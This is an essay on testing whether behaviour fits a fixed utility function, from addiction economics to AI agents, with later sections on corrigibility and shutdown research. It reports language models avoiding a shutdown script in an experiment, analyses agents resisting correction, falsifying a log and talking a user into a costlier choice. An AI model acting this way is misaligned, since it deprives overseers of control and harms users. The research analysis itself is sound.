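Suppose δ is 1, so the stock is just what she smoked yesterday. If she did not smoke yesterday, a packet today gives her 6 points and going without gives 0. If she did smoke yesterday, a packet today gives 5 and going without gives −3. Yesterday's packet makes her worse off today whatever she does, but it raises her gain from smoking today from 6 points to 8. She loses a point for each pound she spends. She has not smoked before, and she plans for two days.

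| Plan | £4 on both days | £4 today, £9 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke on both days | 3 | −2 |
| Smoke today only | −1 | −1 |
| Smoke tomorrow only | 2 | −3 |
| Never smoke | 0 | 0 |

If the price stays at £4, she smokes on both days. If she learns that it will rise to £9 tomorrow, she smokes on neither day, even though today's price is the same. A person who thought only about today would smoke today in both cases. The model therefore predicts that an expected price rise reduces smoking before it happens.

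In 1994 Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy tested a version of the model on cigarette sales. Other economists then tested it on alcohol, cocaine, caffeine and cinema, and according to a review that Demuynck and Verriest cite, its main predictions held in almost every test. But Auld and Grootendorst found in 2004 that the usual method tends to indicate addiction wherever total sales change smoothly over time, and that it made milk look more addictive than cigarettes.

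This supports the charge that the model can explain anything, but the fault lies partly in the method, which assumed a particular formula for utility. The model itself rules some things out. If δ is 1/2, a person who smoked eight cigarettes two days ago and none yesterday has a stock of 4, and so does a person who smoked none two days ago and four yesterday. If they have the same utility function, prices and money, they must smoke the same amount today. But an observer who sees them smoke different amounts doesn't know δ and can try another value.

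### Crawford's test

In *Habits Revealed*, Crawford (2009) asked whether any utility function of a certain kind could fit a household's purchases exactly, without assuming a particular formula. In the simplest version, utility in each period depends on what the household buys now and on how much of the habit-forming good it bought in the previous period. The function is the same in every period, and further units of a good add less and less to it. The household foresees prices and interest rates, and discounts later utility by a constant factor β.

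The test splits the price of tobacco into two parts,

p_t = a_t + b_{t+1},

where a_t is what smoking now is worth to the household now, and b_{t+1} is what it will be worth in the next period. For a harmful habit b is negative or zero. A packet that costs £4 and will do £1 worth of harm next quarter must be worth £5 now.

Let x_t be the list of everything that affects utility in period t, including the previous period's tobacco, and let π_t be the list of matching prices, divided by β^(t−1). The household passes if, for some β and some way of splitting the tobacco prices, every cycle of periods satisfies

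Σ π_s · (x_t − x_s) ≥ 0,

where t is the period that follows s in the cycle. For a cycle of two periods, this reduces to (π_1 − π_2) · (x_2 − x_1) ≥ 0. Roughly, the household must buy more of things when they are cheaper. If one price alone differed between the two periods, the household could not have bought more of that good when it was dearer.

For any given β, a computer can determine whether a suitable split exists. Crawford tried values from 0.95 to 1 in steps of 0.005 and tested each household separately, so tastes could differ between households in any way.

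Crawford's data came from a Spanish survey that followed families for up to eight quarters between 1985 and 1997. He studied couples in which the husband worked full-time and the wife had no paid job, and used their spending on fourteen groups of goods. Of these households, 2,388 bought tobacco. He also calculated how often each test would reject a shopper who spent money at random, and the third column of the table shows these rates.

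| What utility may depend on | Households that pass | Random shoppers who pass | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current purchases only | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Also last quarter's tobacco | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |
| Also tobacco in the last two quarters | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 |
| Also last quarter's purchases of every good | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 |

With two quarters of tobacco and one quarter of everything else, all but three households passed. But the third column shows that four in five random shoppers can pass too, so passing is weak evidence of habits. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed judging a theory by the difference in the last column. By that measure, the model with one quarter's memory does no better than chance, and the model with two quarters' memory does moderately well.

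Failing is not conclusive either, because the test allows no error. For half of the households that failed with one quarter's memory, changing the interest rate by about half a percentage point was enough to make them pass. Households may well have borrowed at rates that differed from the national average by more than that.

Demuynck and Verriest ran a similar test of Becker and Murphy's model on 671 households from the same survey. The model, which uses a stock of addiction, fitted 53% of households and 38% of random shoppers, a difference of 15 points. For a model with a one-quarter memory, the difference was 3 points. A model with a two-quarter memory fitted 94% of households but 96% of random shoppers, so it had no value as a theory of these families. The stock reaches back further than two quarters, but it reduces the whole past to one number. How strict the test is depends less on how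 far back the memory goes than on how freely the utility function can use it.

### How a longer memory weakens the test

Suppose a woman takes a free tea or coffee from a machine every day. Nothing about the machine changes, she is never indifferent between the drinks, and she expects to go on using it indefinitely. If her utility depends only on today's drink, she will always choose the same one. If it also depends on yesterday's drink, her choice can change from day to day, but yesterday's drink must determine it.

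An observer records what a woman drinks over five days: coffee, tea, coffee, tea, tea. Preferences that depend only on the previous day's drink cannot explain her choices, because she followed tea with coffee on day three and with tea on day five. Preferences that depend on the previous two days' drinks also fail, because she followed coffee then tea with coffee on day three and with tea on day five. Preferences that depend on the previous three days' drinks fit her choices, because no three-drink sequence comes before more than one choice.

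There are 32 possible records for five days. The longer the memory, the more of them fit some stable utility function:

| Past days that may matter | Records that fit, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 22 |
| 3 | 30 |
| 4 | 32 |

With a memory of four days, every five-day record fits, so watching her for five days tests nothing. Crawford's test also rules nothing out when utility may depend on as many past quarters as the survey covers. He notes an earlier proof by Felix Kubler that no test of this kind exists for utility functions that can link periods without restriction. This is the triviality result again, but here the test weakens gradually as the memory gets longer, and one can measure how much it still rules out at each step.

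Extra data does not always help, because different theories can fit exactly the same records. Crawford and Polisson (2013), in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, show that no finite set of prices, interest rates and purchases can distinguish habit formation from pleasure in anticipating later consumption, unless the economist assumes more about the form of utility.

### When changing tastes look like stable ones

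A person whose tastes do change can also leave a record that fits one unchanging utility function. Suppose that a woman has £120 to spend over three years, with no interest and no inflation. In the first year she values a spending plan at

U_1 = ln c_1 + ½ ln c_2 + ½ ln c_3,

where c_1, c_2 and c_3 are her spending in each year and ln is the natural logarithm. In the second year she values the rest of the plan at

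U_2 = ln c_2 + ½ ln c_3.

A consumer has £120 to spend over three years and always counts the present year double, as Strotz's consumer might. In the first year, she plans to spend £60 that year and £30 in each of the next two. In the second year, she splits the remaining £60 two to one, so she spends £40 that year and £20 in the third.

If she had foreseen this, she would still have spent £60 in the first year. With logarithms, the share of her money that she spends now does not depend on how she will later divide the rest. Naive and sophisticated choice therefore give the same result, and a person with the fixed utility function

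Û = ln c_1 + ⅔ ln c_2 + ⅓ ln c_3

would also spend £60, £40 and £20, without ever changing her mind.

Selden and Wei found two general conditions under which this happens at all prices and incomes. One is that her tastes in the two years have the forms

U_1 = f_1(g(c_1) · c_2, g(c_1) · c_3) and U_2 = f_2(g(c_1) · c_2, g(c_1) · c_3),

with the same g but possibly different f. Her spending in the first year then depends on g and not on later prices, so a disagreement about the later years has no effect on it. The unchanging utility function is simply the second year's formula applied to all three years. The logarithmic example is a case of this.

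The other condition is that

U_1 = f(c_1) + g_1(c_2) + c_3 and U_2 = g_2(c_2) + c_3.

Here utility is linear in the final year's spending, so that spending adjusts to offset any change in the plan for the second year. The fixed function, f(c_1) + g_2(c_2) + c_3, takes its first term from U_1 and the other two from U_2.

If neither condition holds, such a function may not exist. If each logarithm in the example is replaced with a square root, the naive woman spends £80, £32 and £8, while the sophisticated one spends about £83, £30 and £7. Selden and Wei show that no unchanging utility function accounts for preferences of this type. They leave open whether one might exist for other kinds of changing taste.

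Even when a fixed function exists, she is safe from exploitation only in an ordinary market where she knows the later prices. In the logarithmic case, a trader could charge her a small fee in the first year to lock in £30 for each later year, because that is what she then wants. In the second year he could charge her again to unlock the money. She would end up with £40 and £20 in the later years, as she would have without him, less the two fees. Her spending record from before she met the trader would fit Û perfectly.

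Kannai, Selden and Wei (2015) point out in *On Integrability and Changing Tastes* that purchases can pass the standard test for maximising one utility function even if the buyer's tastes have changed, which limits what tests like Crawford's can show. Here a record of her plans would have been more useful than a record of her spending, because she planned to spend £30 in the second year but spent £40.

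### Which changes of plan count as evidence

Several experiments do record plans. In a well-known 1998 study, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week. About 50% chose a healthy one. A week later, the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again, and only about 20% chose the healthy snack. Many economists took this as a clear case of time inconsistency.

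Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, showed that it need not be. Suppose that on four days in five a person feels normal and prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 point. On the fifth she has eaten too much and prefers the healthy one by 5 points. A week ahead she doesn't know which kind of day it will be, so the healthy snack is worth more to her on average by

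0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2.

A person who does not yet know how she will feel orders the healthy snack in advance, and four times out of five she changes her order on the day. Her utility function never changes, and she makes no mistake. If 38% of people are like her and the other 62% already know how they will feel, 50% choose the healthy snack in advance and 20% choose it on the day. About 30% switch from healthy to unhealthy, and nobody switches the other way.

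Their main theorem gives the exact limits. An observer knows a person's early ranking of some options, and how often each possible ranking occurs later. She is time consistent if some utility u_ω(x), defined for each option x in each circumstance ω, explains her later rankings, and its average, with the correct probabilities, explains her early ranking. The theorem covers options that lie along a line, such as hours of work. It assumes that her later rankings have no ties and are single-peaked, meaning that she likes options less the further they are from her favourite on either side. With only two options, rankings are always single-peaked.

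If the observer knows the whole early ranking, the theorem states that the data fit a time-consistent person if and only if they contain no simple dominance violation. A simple dominance violation is a pair of options x and y such that

- early on, she ranks y at least as high as x;
- later, she ranks x at least as high as y in every circumstance that can occur;
- at least one of these rankings is strict.

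If the observer knows only part of her early ranking, the data must also be free of longer cycles of the same type, in which early rankings and unanimous later rankings alternate until they return to the starting option.

A reversal refutes time consistency only if it happens every time. Suppose a person orders the healthy snack in advance but then prefers it on only one day in a hundred. Her choices are still time consistent if she prefers the healthy snack by more than 99 points on that day and the other snack by 1 point on each of the other days. The observer sees only which snack she prefers, not by how much, so the data can't rule this out. The proof for a longer list of options is harder, but it also relies on the freedom to choose how strong each preference is. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment with repeated choices of this kind whose data contain a violation.

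The same problem affects measurements of how inconsistent people are. In another of their examples, a worker plans to do half of a task in each of two periods, but on average she does 45% of the task in the first. Economists often summarise such impatience with a number β, which is 1 for a time-consistent person and below 1 for someone who gives the present extra weight. Strack and Taubinsky fitted the same data under different assumptions about how quickly the effort becomes unpleasant and when she learns how tiring the work will be. Their estimates of β ranged from 0.15 to 8.17.

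Time inconsistency can still be observed even if the theorem holds. If the voucher woman changes her mind every week, her choices contain a simple dominance violation.

An observer can also learn how strongly people prefer one option if something, perhaps money they will receive much later, has the same value to them on both dates. Suppose that, on the day, the snack buyer would give up £1 of this money to get the unhealthy snack instead of the healthy one four times in five, and 50p to get the healthy one instead the rest of the time. On average she would pay 70p to get the unhealthy snack, so a time-consistent person would have ordered it. If she ordered the healthy snack, she was inconsistent, although she did not reverse her choice every time.

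A person who pays to remove her own later options also gives evidence of inconsistency. Strack and Taubinsky say this choice is enough to reject their version of time consistency, though it does not show how inconsistent she is. The inference holds only if the outcomes are the snacks alone. Gul and Pesendorfer's saver can choose a locked account and still have one unchanging ranking, because her outcomes include the temptation.

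### What to record about an assistant

An observer can't tell from a record of the voucher assistant's swaps whether it has a fixed utility function over histories, because even swapping twice maximises some fixed function. Recording its plans as well would help, but if it planned on Monday to keep the salad and swapped on Friday, it might have learned something in between rather than changed its utility function.

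The observer can rule out uncertainty as an explanation by asking for a plan for each circumstance. Suppose the woman wants a salad on Monday, and the restaurant has mistakenly given her a salad voucher that will cost £1 to change on Friday. On Monday the observer asks the assistant what to do if she wants a burger on Friday, and sometimes makes the answer binding so that the assistant has a reason to state the choice it prefers. An assistant that assigns 10 points to her getting the meal she wants on Friday, minus any fees, answers that it would pay. An assistant that serves her current wishes answers on Monday that it would not pay, but pays on Friday if she wants a burger then. Uncertainty cannot explain this change, because the question already specified what she would want.

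For the comparison to work, the record has to include what the assistant knew at each point and what else it could have done, and it should start early enough to cover the history that affects the assistant's choices. Demuynck and Verriest had to guess each household's initial stock of addiction from its first two quarters of smoking, because the survey began long after the households started smoking. Similarly, an assistant whose utility depends on what its principal wanted last month may look erratic to an observer whose record starts this week.

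The observer also has to decide, before looking at the choices, which parts of the past may matter. If the assistant may take into account which of two meals the woman wanted on each of the last six days, there are 64 possible pasts. Until one of them comes up a second time, some utility function fits any set of choices. This is a serious obstacle with people, because nobody can live through the same week twice. But an observer with a saved copy of an artificial assistant can give it the same week as often as necessary, change only Friday's fee or only Monday's wish, and see whether one utility function fits all the choices.

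## Limiting what an AI agent's utility may depend on

A designer has to decide which parts of the past the utility function U may depend on, as does an observer who tests a saved copy of an assistant. The same decision faces anyone who argues that future AI systems will be dangerous because they will maximise a utility function. Any behaviour maximises some function of whole histories, so such arguments have content only if they limit what U may depend on. But these limits can also exclude the changes of mind that U was meant to reflect.

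### Final states only

Suppose U may depend only on the final state, which in the voucher story is the voucher the woman holds on Friday night and the money she has left. Swapping twice and doing nothing both leave her with the burger voucher, but doing nothing leaves her with £2 more, so an assistant that prefers her to have more money will not swap twice. The function that made swapping twice the best plan gave points for the voucher she held on Monday, which a function of the final state cannot do.

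The restriction works only with the assumption about money. The restaurant's assistant, which scores a point for every pound she spends on swaps, still swaps twice even if its utility depends only on Friday night.

If the assistant's utility depends only on the final state, it can still try to get the woman the meal she wants on Friday night as cheaply as possible, because that state can include what she wants then. But it must treat two women alike if both hold a salad voucher on Friday and both want a burger, even if one asked for the salad on Monday and the other never did. A promise or a week of pressure affects the assistant's utility only if it changes the state on Friday night.

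Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues from this limit that AI systems should not care only about the future state of the world. A plan that takes power from people now and returns it later leaves them in control at the end, but they do not remain in control throughout. Byrnes sketches an agent that scores each plan on how many paperclips it will produce and on how well it fits the idea that people remain in control, then combines the scores. Such an agent would reject a plan to make itself impossible to correct, because the plan would score badly on control.

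A commenter objected that states contain records. If somebody wrote down every event in a logbook as it happened, a preference about the whole history could be a preference about what the logbook contains at the end. Preferences about histories and preferences about states would then not differ. The commenter added that the world is full of records, and that nobody could secretly alter them all consistently.

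Byrnes replied that it depends on whether the agent can tamper with the logbook. If the U that gave 5 points for matching Monday's wish and 5 for matching Friday's reads Monday's wish from an accurate log, the assistant keeps the salad for the woman who wanted one on Monday, and scores 5. If the assistant can change Monday's entry to "burger", it does so and swaps the salad for a burger, because that scores 7. An assistant whose U depended on what she really wanted on Monday would gain nothing by falsifying the log. If nobody can alter the log, Byrnes thinks it clearer to describe the agent as having preferences about histories and to treat the log as an implementation detail.

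He concedes that a more extreme version of the objection is technically correct. If the laws of physics are reversible, the exact position of every atom in 2050 fixes everything that happened before, so any ranking of histories up to 2050 is also a ranking of final states. But a preference for telling the truth today would become an extremely complicated preference about the positions of atoms in 2050. Restricting utility to final states therefore rules out preferences over histories only if the description of the final state leaves out some details.

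The commenter also pointed out that whether something counts as a state or a history depends on the length of a step. A pupil planning her day can treat a lesson as a single state, while the teacher treats it as a sequence of events. Similarly, if each step in the voucher story lasted a week, Monday's wish and Friday's dinner would belong to the same step.

Another commenter noted that earlier formal work on correcting AI systems, including Armstrong's on utility indifference, already defined utility over whole histories. The commenter suggested that future states were only a simplification for thought experiments. Byrnes expects powerful AI systems to have some preferences about the distant future, because he thinks they will need such preferences to invent things. He objects only to leaving out all other kinds of preferences.

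### Rewards that look only at the present step

Engineers usually restrict U to a Markov reward, which the agent can earn at each step but which does not depend on earlier steps.

Suppose a woman wants fish on one of two evenings and pasta on the other, in either order. The state is just which evening it is. Write f₁ and p₁ for the rewards for fish and pasta on the first evening, and f₂ and p₂ for the second. Fish then pasta must score more than fish twice, and pasta then fish must score more than pasta twice:

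f₁ + p₂ > f₁ + f₂, so p₂ > f₂;

p₁ + f₂ > p₁ + p₂, so f₂ > p₂.

They cannot both hold, so no Markov reward expresses what she wants. Giving the second evening less weight does not help, because the weight multiplies both sides of each comparison.

This is the smallest example that *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses to prove its main theorem. The theorem covers three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories. For each, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward function gives the right result. In the example, no change to the discount rate, or to the rule for how one state follows another, makes the task expressible.

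Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of these sets could not be expressed with a reward function. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also gave an efficient method that finds a suitable reward function if one exists and otherwise determines that there is none.

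*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition for a set of policies to be the optimal set for some Markov reward. The set must consist of all the policies that choose only from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. "Always go in the same direction" does not meet this condition, because if going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal under a Markov reward, then a policy that goes north in some states and east in others is also optimal.

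The condition also implies that the restriction excludes little. Any single policy that picks its action from the current state satisfies the condition, because a penalty for each departure from that policy needs to depend only on the current state and action. If the state records the day, the voucher and the woman's current wish, the assistant that swaps on Monday and swaps back on Friday has such a policy, so it maximises a Markov reward. The restriction rules out behaviour that differs between two visits to the same state, such as keeping the salad for a woman who wanted it on Monday but not for one who never did.

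Adding the principal's attitude to the state recovers some of the lost tasks. Suppose the woman who likes variety always wants, on the second evening, whichever dish she did not have on the first. The designer can then give 1 point on that evening for serving what she wants, and both varied menus score higher than both repetitive ones. This works because her attitude on the second evening shows what she ate on the first. If she craves fish every evening and wants variety only for her health, her craving is the same whatever she ate, and the contradiction returns unless the state also records the first dinner.

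Abel and colleagues took the states as given and set aside reward functions of the whole history. If the designer may choose the states, the Markov condition excludes nothing, because a log of the history can serve as the state.

Abel and colleagues proved that a reward function can exist for a task in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses the task in all of them. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will work in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward function, even if one exists for each possible environment.

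### Functions shorter than the behaviour

The function in the triviality result contains a complete copy of the policy, so it takes slightly longer to describe than the policy does. One could therefore count a utility function only if it is shorter than a direct description of the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues turn this idea into a probability. Their observer starts out thinking it equally likely that a system is an agent or a device, and then calculates

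P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the average probability that goal-based descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the average for descriptions that map inputs directly to outputs. Both averages give shorter descriptions more weight, so ten extra bits reduce a description's weight about a thousandfold.

One of their examples is the part of the program AlphaGo that chooses moves without searching ahead. Describing it directly takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the description "it wants to win at go" is short. An assistant that chose between two meals on 100 evenings with no pattern would be the opposite case. Listing its choices takes 100 bits, and any utility function that explains them has to include the list.

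Requiring a utility function to be short does not separate good assistants from bad ones. "A point for each dinner she did not ask for" is almost as short as "a point for each dinner she asked for", and the function that favours swapping twice is also short.

U can easily accommodate a principal whose preferences change if it can refer to her wishes in a few words. Orseau and colleagues also allow for agents whose own goals change, giving a change of goal at step t a probability of 1/(t + 1). A change at step 9, for example, multiplies an explanation's probability by 1/10. If the principal changes her mind often, it is therefore simpler to describe her assistant as having one goal that mentions her wishes than as having a new goal each time.

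A critic of Byrnes argued that somebody has to write down the utility function of an agent that prefers people to remain in control, beyond saying that such an agent is possible. The critic added that a function with all the intended properties might be so complex that training would be unlikely to produce it.

The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a one-letter command for "burger when it rains, salad otherwise", a function that rewards this rule is shorter than one that rewards doing what the woman asks. The invariance theorem limits this problem. The lengths of a function's shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the languages. With a long enough record of behaviour, this difference stops mattering. But if the translator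 takes 1,000 bits and two explanations differ by 20, the choice of language can decide which is shorter.

The same theorem limits how much shorter the goal can be than a direct description of the behaviour. The direct description can include a general-purpose planner, so it needs to be longer than the goal by at most the planner's length. Orseau and colleagues weaken this limit by penalising devices for computing time, the same change that risked making everything look like an agent. An observer therefore has to choose the language and the penalty before looking at the behaviour, just as an economist has to choose how much of the past a habit may depend on.

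### Counting the utility functions that favour shutdown

Some arguments that AI systems will seek power rely on counting utility functions, so their conclusions are affected by what a utility function may depend on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an environment from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The agent's first move takes it into a room on the left, a room on the right, or a state in which it stays shut down for good. It cannot leave a room after entering, but it has some choice of where to go inside. If rewards attach to states and the agent cares about its long-run average reward, it will tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is one state and each room offers several. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that care enough about the future would generally gather resources at the expense of other agents.

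Turner also worked through a case about correction, in which an agent's utility depends on whether it finishes at A, B or C. At the start, the agent can let people correct it, after which it always goes to A, or it can disable the correction and choose any of the three. For any U that gives each outcome a different value, the table shows how often a best plan allows the correction across all the ways of shuffling those values among the outcomes.

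| What U may depend on | Different outcomes | Share of shufflings in which a best plan allows correction |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent finishes | 3 | 1/3 |
| Where it finishes and whether anyone corrected it | 4 | 1/4 |
| Every action it takes | 6 | 1/2 |

For the last row, suppose the agent presses a button marked A, B or C after its first choice, and the buttons do nothing once people have corrected the agent. Three of the six possible sequences of actions begin by allowing the correction. As the number of places to finish grows, the first two shares shrink towards zero, but the last stays at one half. Turner notes that the tendency to seek power disappears when nothing depends on chance and utility functions range over sequences of actions and observations.

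Half of the functions in the last row favour disabling the correction, because they give the highest value to a sequence that begins that way. The wider domain therefore shows that the count depends on which outcomes the theorist chose to distinguish, not that agents would be safe.

A count also doesn't show which functions training will produce. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to address this. It considers an agent that, in a new situation, can shut down or move to states it never met in training. Some of these states are recurrent, meaning that the agent can keep coming back to them. Suppose that shutting down gives a reward of 10 once, that a recurrent state gives a reward of 1 on every second step, and that each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. Counting from its first reward, the recurrent state is worth about 5.3, so the agent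 shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and the recurrent state about 53, so the agent doesn't shut down. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping the two rewards makes it worse than the recurrent state, and the training record is consistent with either version.

The conclusion that shutdown is unlikely follows only if training is equally likely to produce either version. Thorstad (2026) rejects that assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one, because it has learned about theft and not just about particular cases. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but it applies equally to the reassuring figure of one half, so neither count is a forecast of what training will produce.

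### Why accepting every correction is incoherent

Turner's other argument does not rely on counting. He calls an agent strictly corrigible to a correction if all its best plans let the correction happen, and weakly corrigible if at least one does. A principal who may change her mind needs an agent that would accept correction towards whichever of A, B or C she comes to want.

Suppose U depends only on where the agent finishes. To be strictly corrigible to A, the agent must value A more than the best place it could reach by disabling the correction. This is impossible because A is one of those places. To be weakly corrigible to all three corrections, the agent must value A, B and C equally, which leaves it with no preference about where it finishes.

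If U can also depend on whether a correction happened, the designer could give 5 points to finishing anywhere after a correction and 4 to finishing anywhere without one. The agent then accepts all three corrections. But in a world where people would correct it only if it provoked them, it gains a point by provoking them. Turner concludes that an agent that accepts every correction without ever seeking one has preferences over final states that violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

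The conflict is with a fixed ranking of final states, whereas a utility function over histories can assign −1 to disabling a correction and −1 to provoking one. Turner considered a penalty for disabling and called it a "hacky prohibition" rather than a deep solution. This approach also raises the general difficulty with U, since somebody has to define what counts as provoking a correction.

Turner thought it more promising to penalise an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of goals, relative to doing nothing. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, preventing the shutdown greatly changes what the agent can do, so it receives a large penalty. This works only in a narrow range of situations. He later added a warning that the analysis treats reward functions as specifying a system's goals, which he now considers a misconception about how training works.

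### Whether a request belongs in the history

In 2024 Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about agents that can influence whether anyone presses their shutdown button. Under six conditions, an agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what will happen when nobody presses it, and will reliably cause someone to press it if it prefers what will happen when somebody does. Most of the conditions are familiar, such as transitivity and reasoning backwards from later choices. One requires the agent to be indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did about the button, which in effect limits what U may depend on.

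Thorstad argues that the limit is natural only because the histories in the theorem leave out the principal's request. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when he asks. If each history begins with a request to shut down, or with no request, the agent learns from a request that somebody thinks it dangerous to continue, which is evidence that it is. A history in which the agent was asked to stop and prevented the button from being pressed also now differs from one in which it was asked and complied, because only the second respects the request. An agent that cares about human preferences would not be indifferent between them.

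Thornley doubts that developers can reliably train an agent to care in this way, because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user.

Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test on three leading models, researchers at DeepMind eliminated the behaviour by explaining how to comply. A clear request in the history can make a large difference. But, as Thorstad notes,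 nothing harmful was at stake in the maths task, so the experiment cannot show how a model would respond if much more depended on its continuing to run.

### Preferences only between histories of equal length

Thornley's 2025 proposal is meant for agents that developers may have failed to align. He would train an agent to have preferences between many pairs of histories of the same length, but none between histories of different lengths. A history's length is the number of steps before shutdown. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

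This could seem to produce an agent that resists shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that a competent agent never regards any length as impossible. If it allows shutdown, it may still survive, and if it resists, it may still fail. It is therefore choosing between lotteries that contain the same possible lengths, and between these it can have preferences. Three conditions then determine what it does:

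- it has no preference between lotteries that have no length in common;
- if it has no preference between some prospects, it will not pay to make one of them more likely than another;
- it never chooses an option when it prefers another that is available.

An agent that satisfies the second condition is like a customer who doesn't mind which ice cream a spinning wheel gives her, and so will not bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

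Thornley derives a property he calls Neutrality from the first two conditions. If one option is at least as good as another for every possible length, and better for some length, the agent chooses it, however the two options affect the chance of each length. For example, an agent that wants only paperclips would allow shutdown if resisting it meant making one fewer paperclip at every length.

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Average |
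|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average would resist. Thornley's agent allows shutdown, because it gets more paperclips that way whether shutdown comes early or late. With the third condition added, he proves that the agent never resists when resisting would mean fewer paperclips in both cases. He argues that resisting nearly always would, since effort put into it cannot go into making paperclips.

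Neutrality does not decide every choice. Suppose an assistant can add $1 to its user's account now, or invest and add $3 later if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better by $1 if shutdown comes early, and investing is better by $2 if it comes late. Thornley proves that if the agent's preferences also satisfy transitivity and a weak form of independence, it adds up its expected utilities for the different lengths, on scales its designers can set in training. If both lengths count equally, investing scores 3 and taking the dollar scores 2, so the assistant invests. The agent acts as if it were certain that it could not affect when it will be shut down.

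That makes the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. Whichever it chooses, it makes another $100 if it isn't shut down early. Earning the money legally yields $100 on average and stealing yields $3, but the agent steals because that leaves it a dollar richer whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to dislike stealing.

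Thorstad makes the same complaint about agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained on small grids to collect coins. He compares them to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. In one grid, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in a two-step run and two in a five-step run. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets two. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5. If the five-step run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not reflect this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best policy for the same length.

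Thornley's own example of stealing shows that this drawback is not limited to a toy grid. But the agent ignores its effect on its own survival in every case, good or bad, and that is also why it does not resist shutdown. Whether the drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely an agent without this restriction is to resist, and Thornley and Thorstad disagree about that.

The protection can also fail if an agent treats its own survival as evidence of its power. If it thinks that surviving after it resisted would show it to be powerful enough to make ten paperclips instead of two, resisting is no longer worse at every length, and it may resist. Thornley expects such cases to be mild because surviving after a small effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting and would probably fail. An agent might also prevent shutdown by accident,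 for example by building a factory on top of the only shutdown button, so he recommends having several ways to shut it down.

The restriction helps much less when a principal changes her mind while the agent keeps running. In the voucher case with a £3 fee on Friday, the assistant scored more by talking the woman into wanting the burger than by waiting. Both histories end on Friday night, so they have the same length, and the restriction allows the agent to prefer persuasion. Unless the designer also leaves histories in which she changes her mind unranked against those in which she does not, her only remedy under the proposal is to switch the agent off and give it a different utility function.
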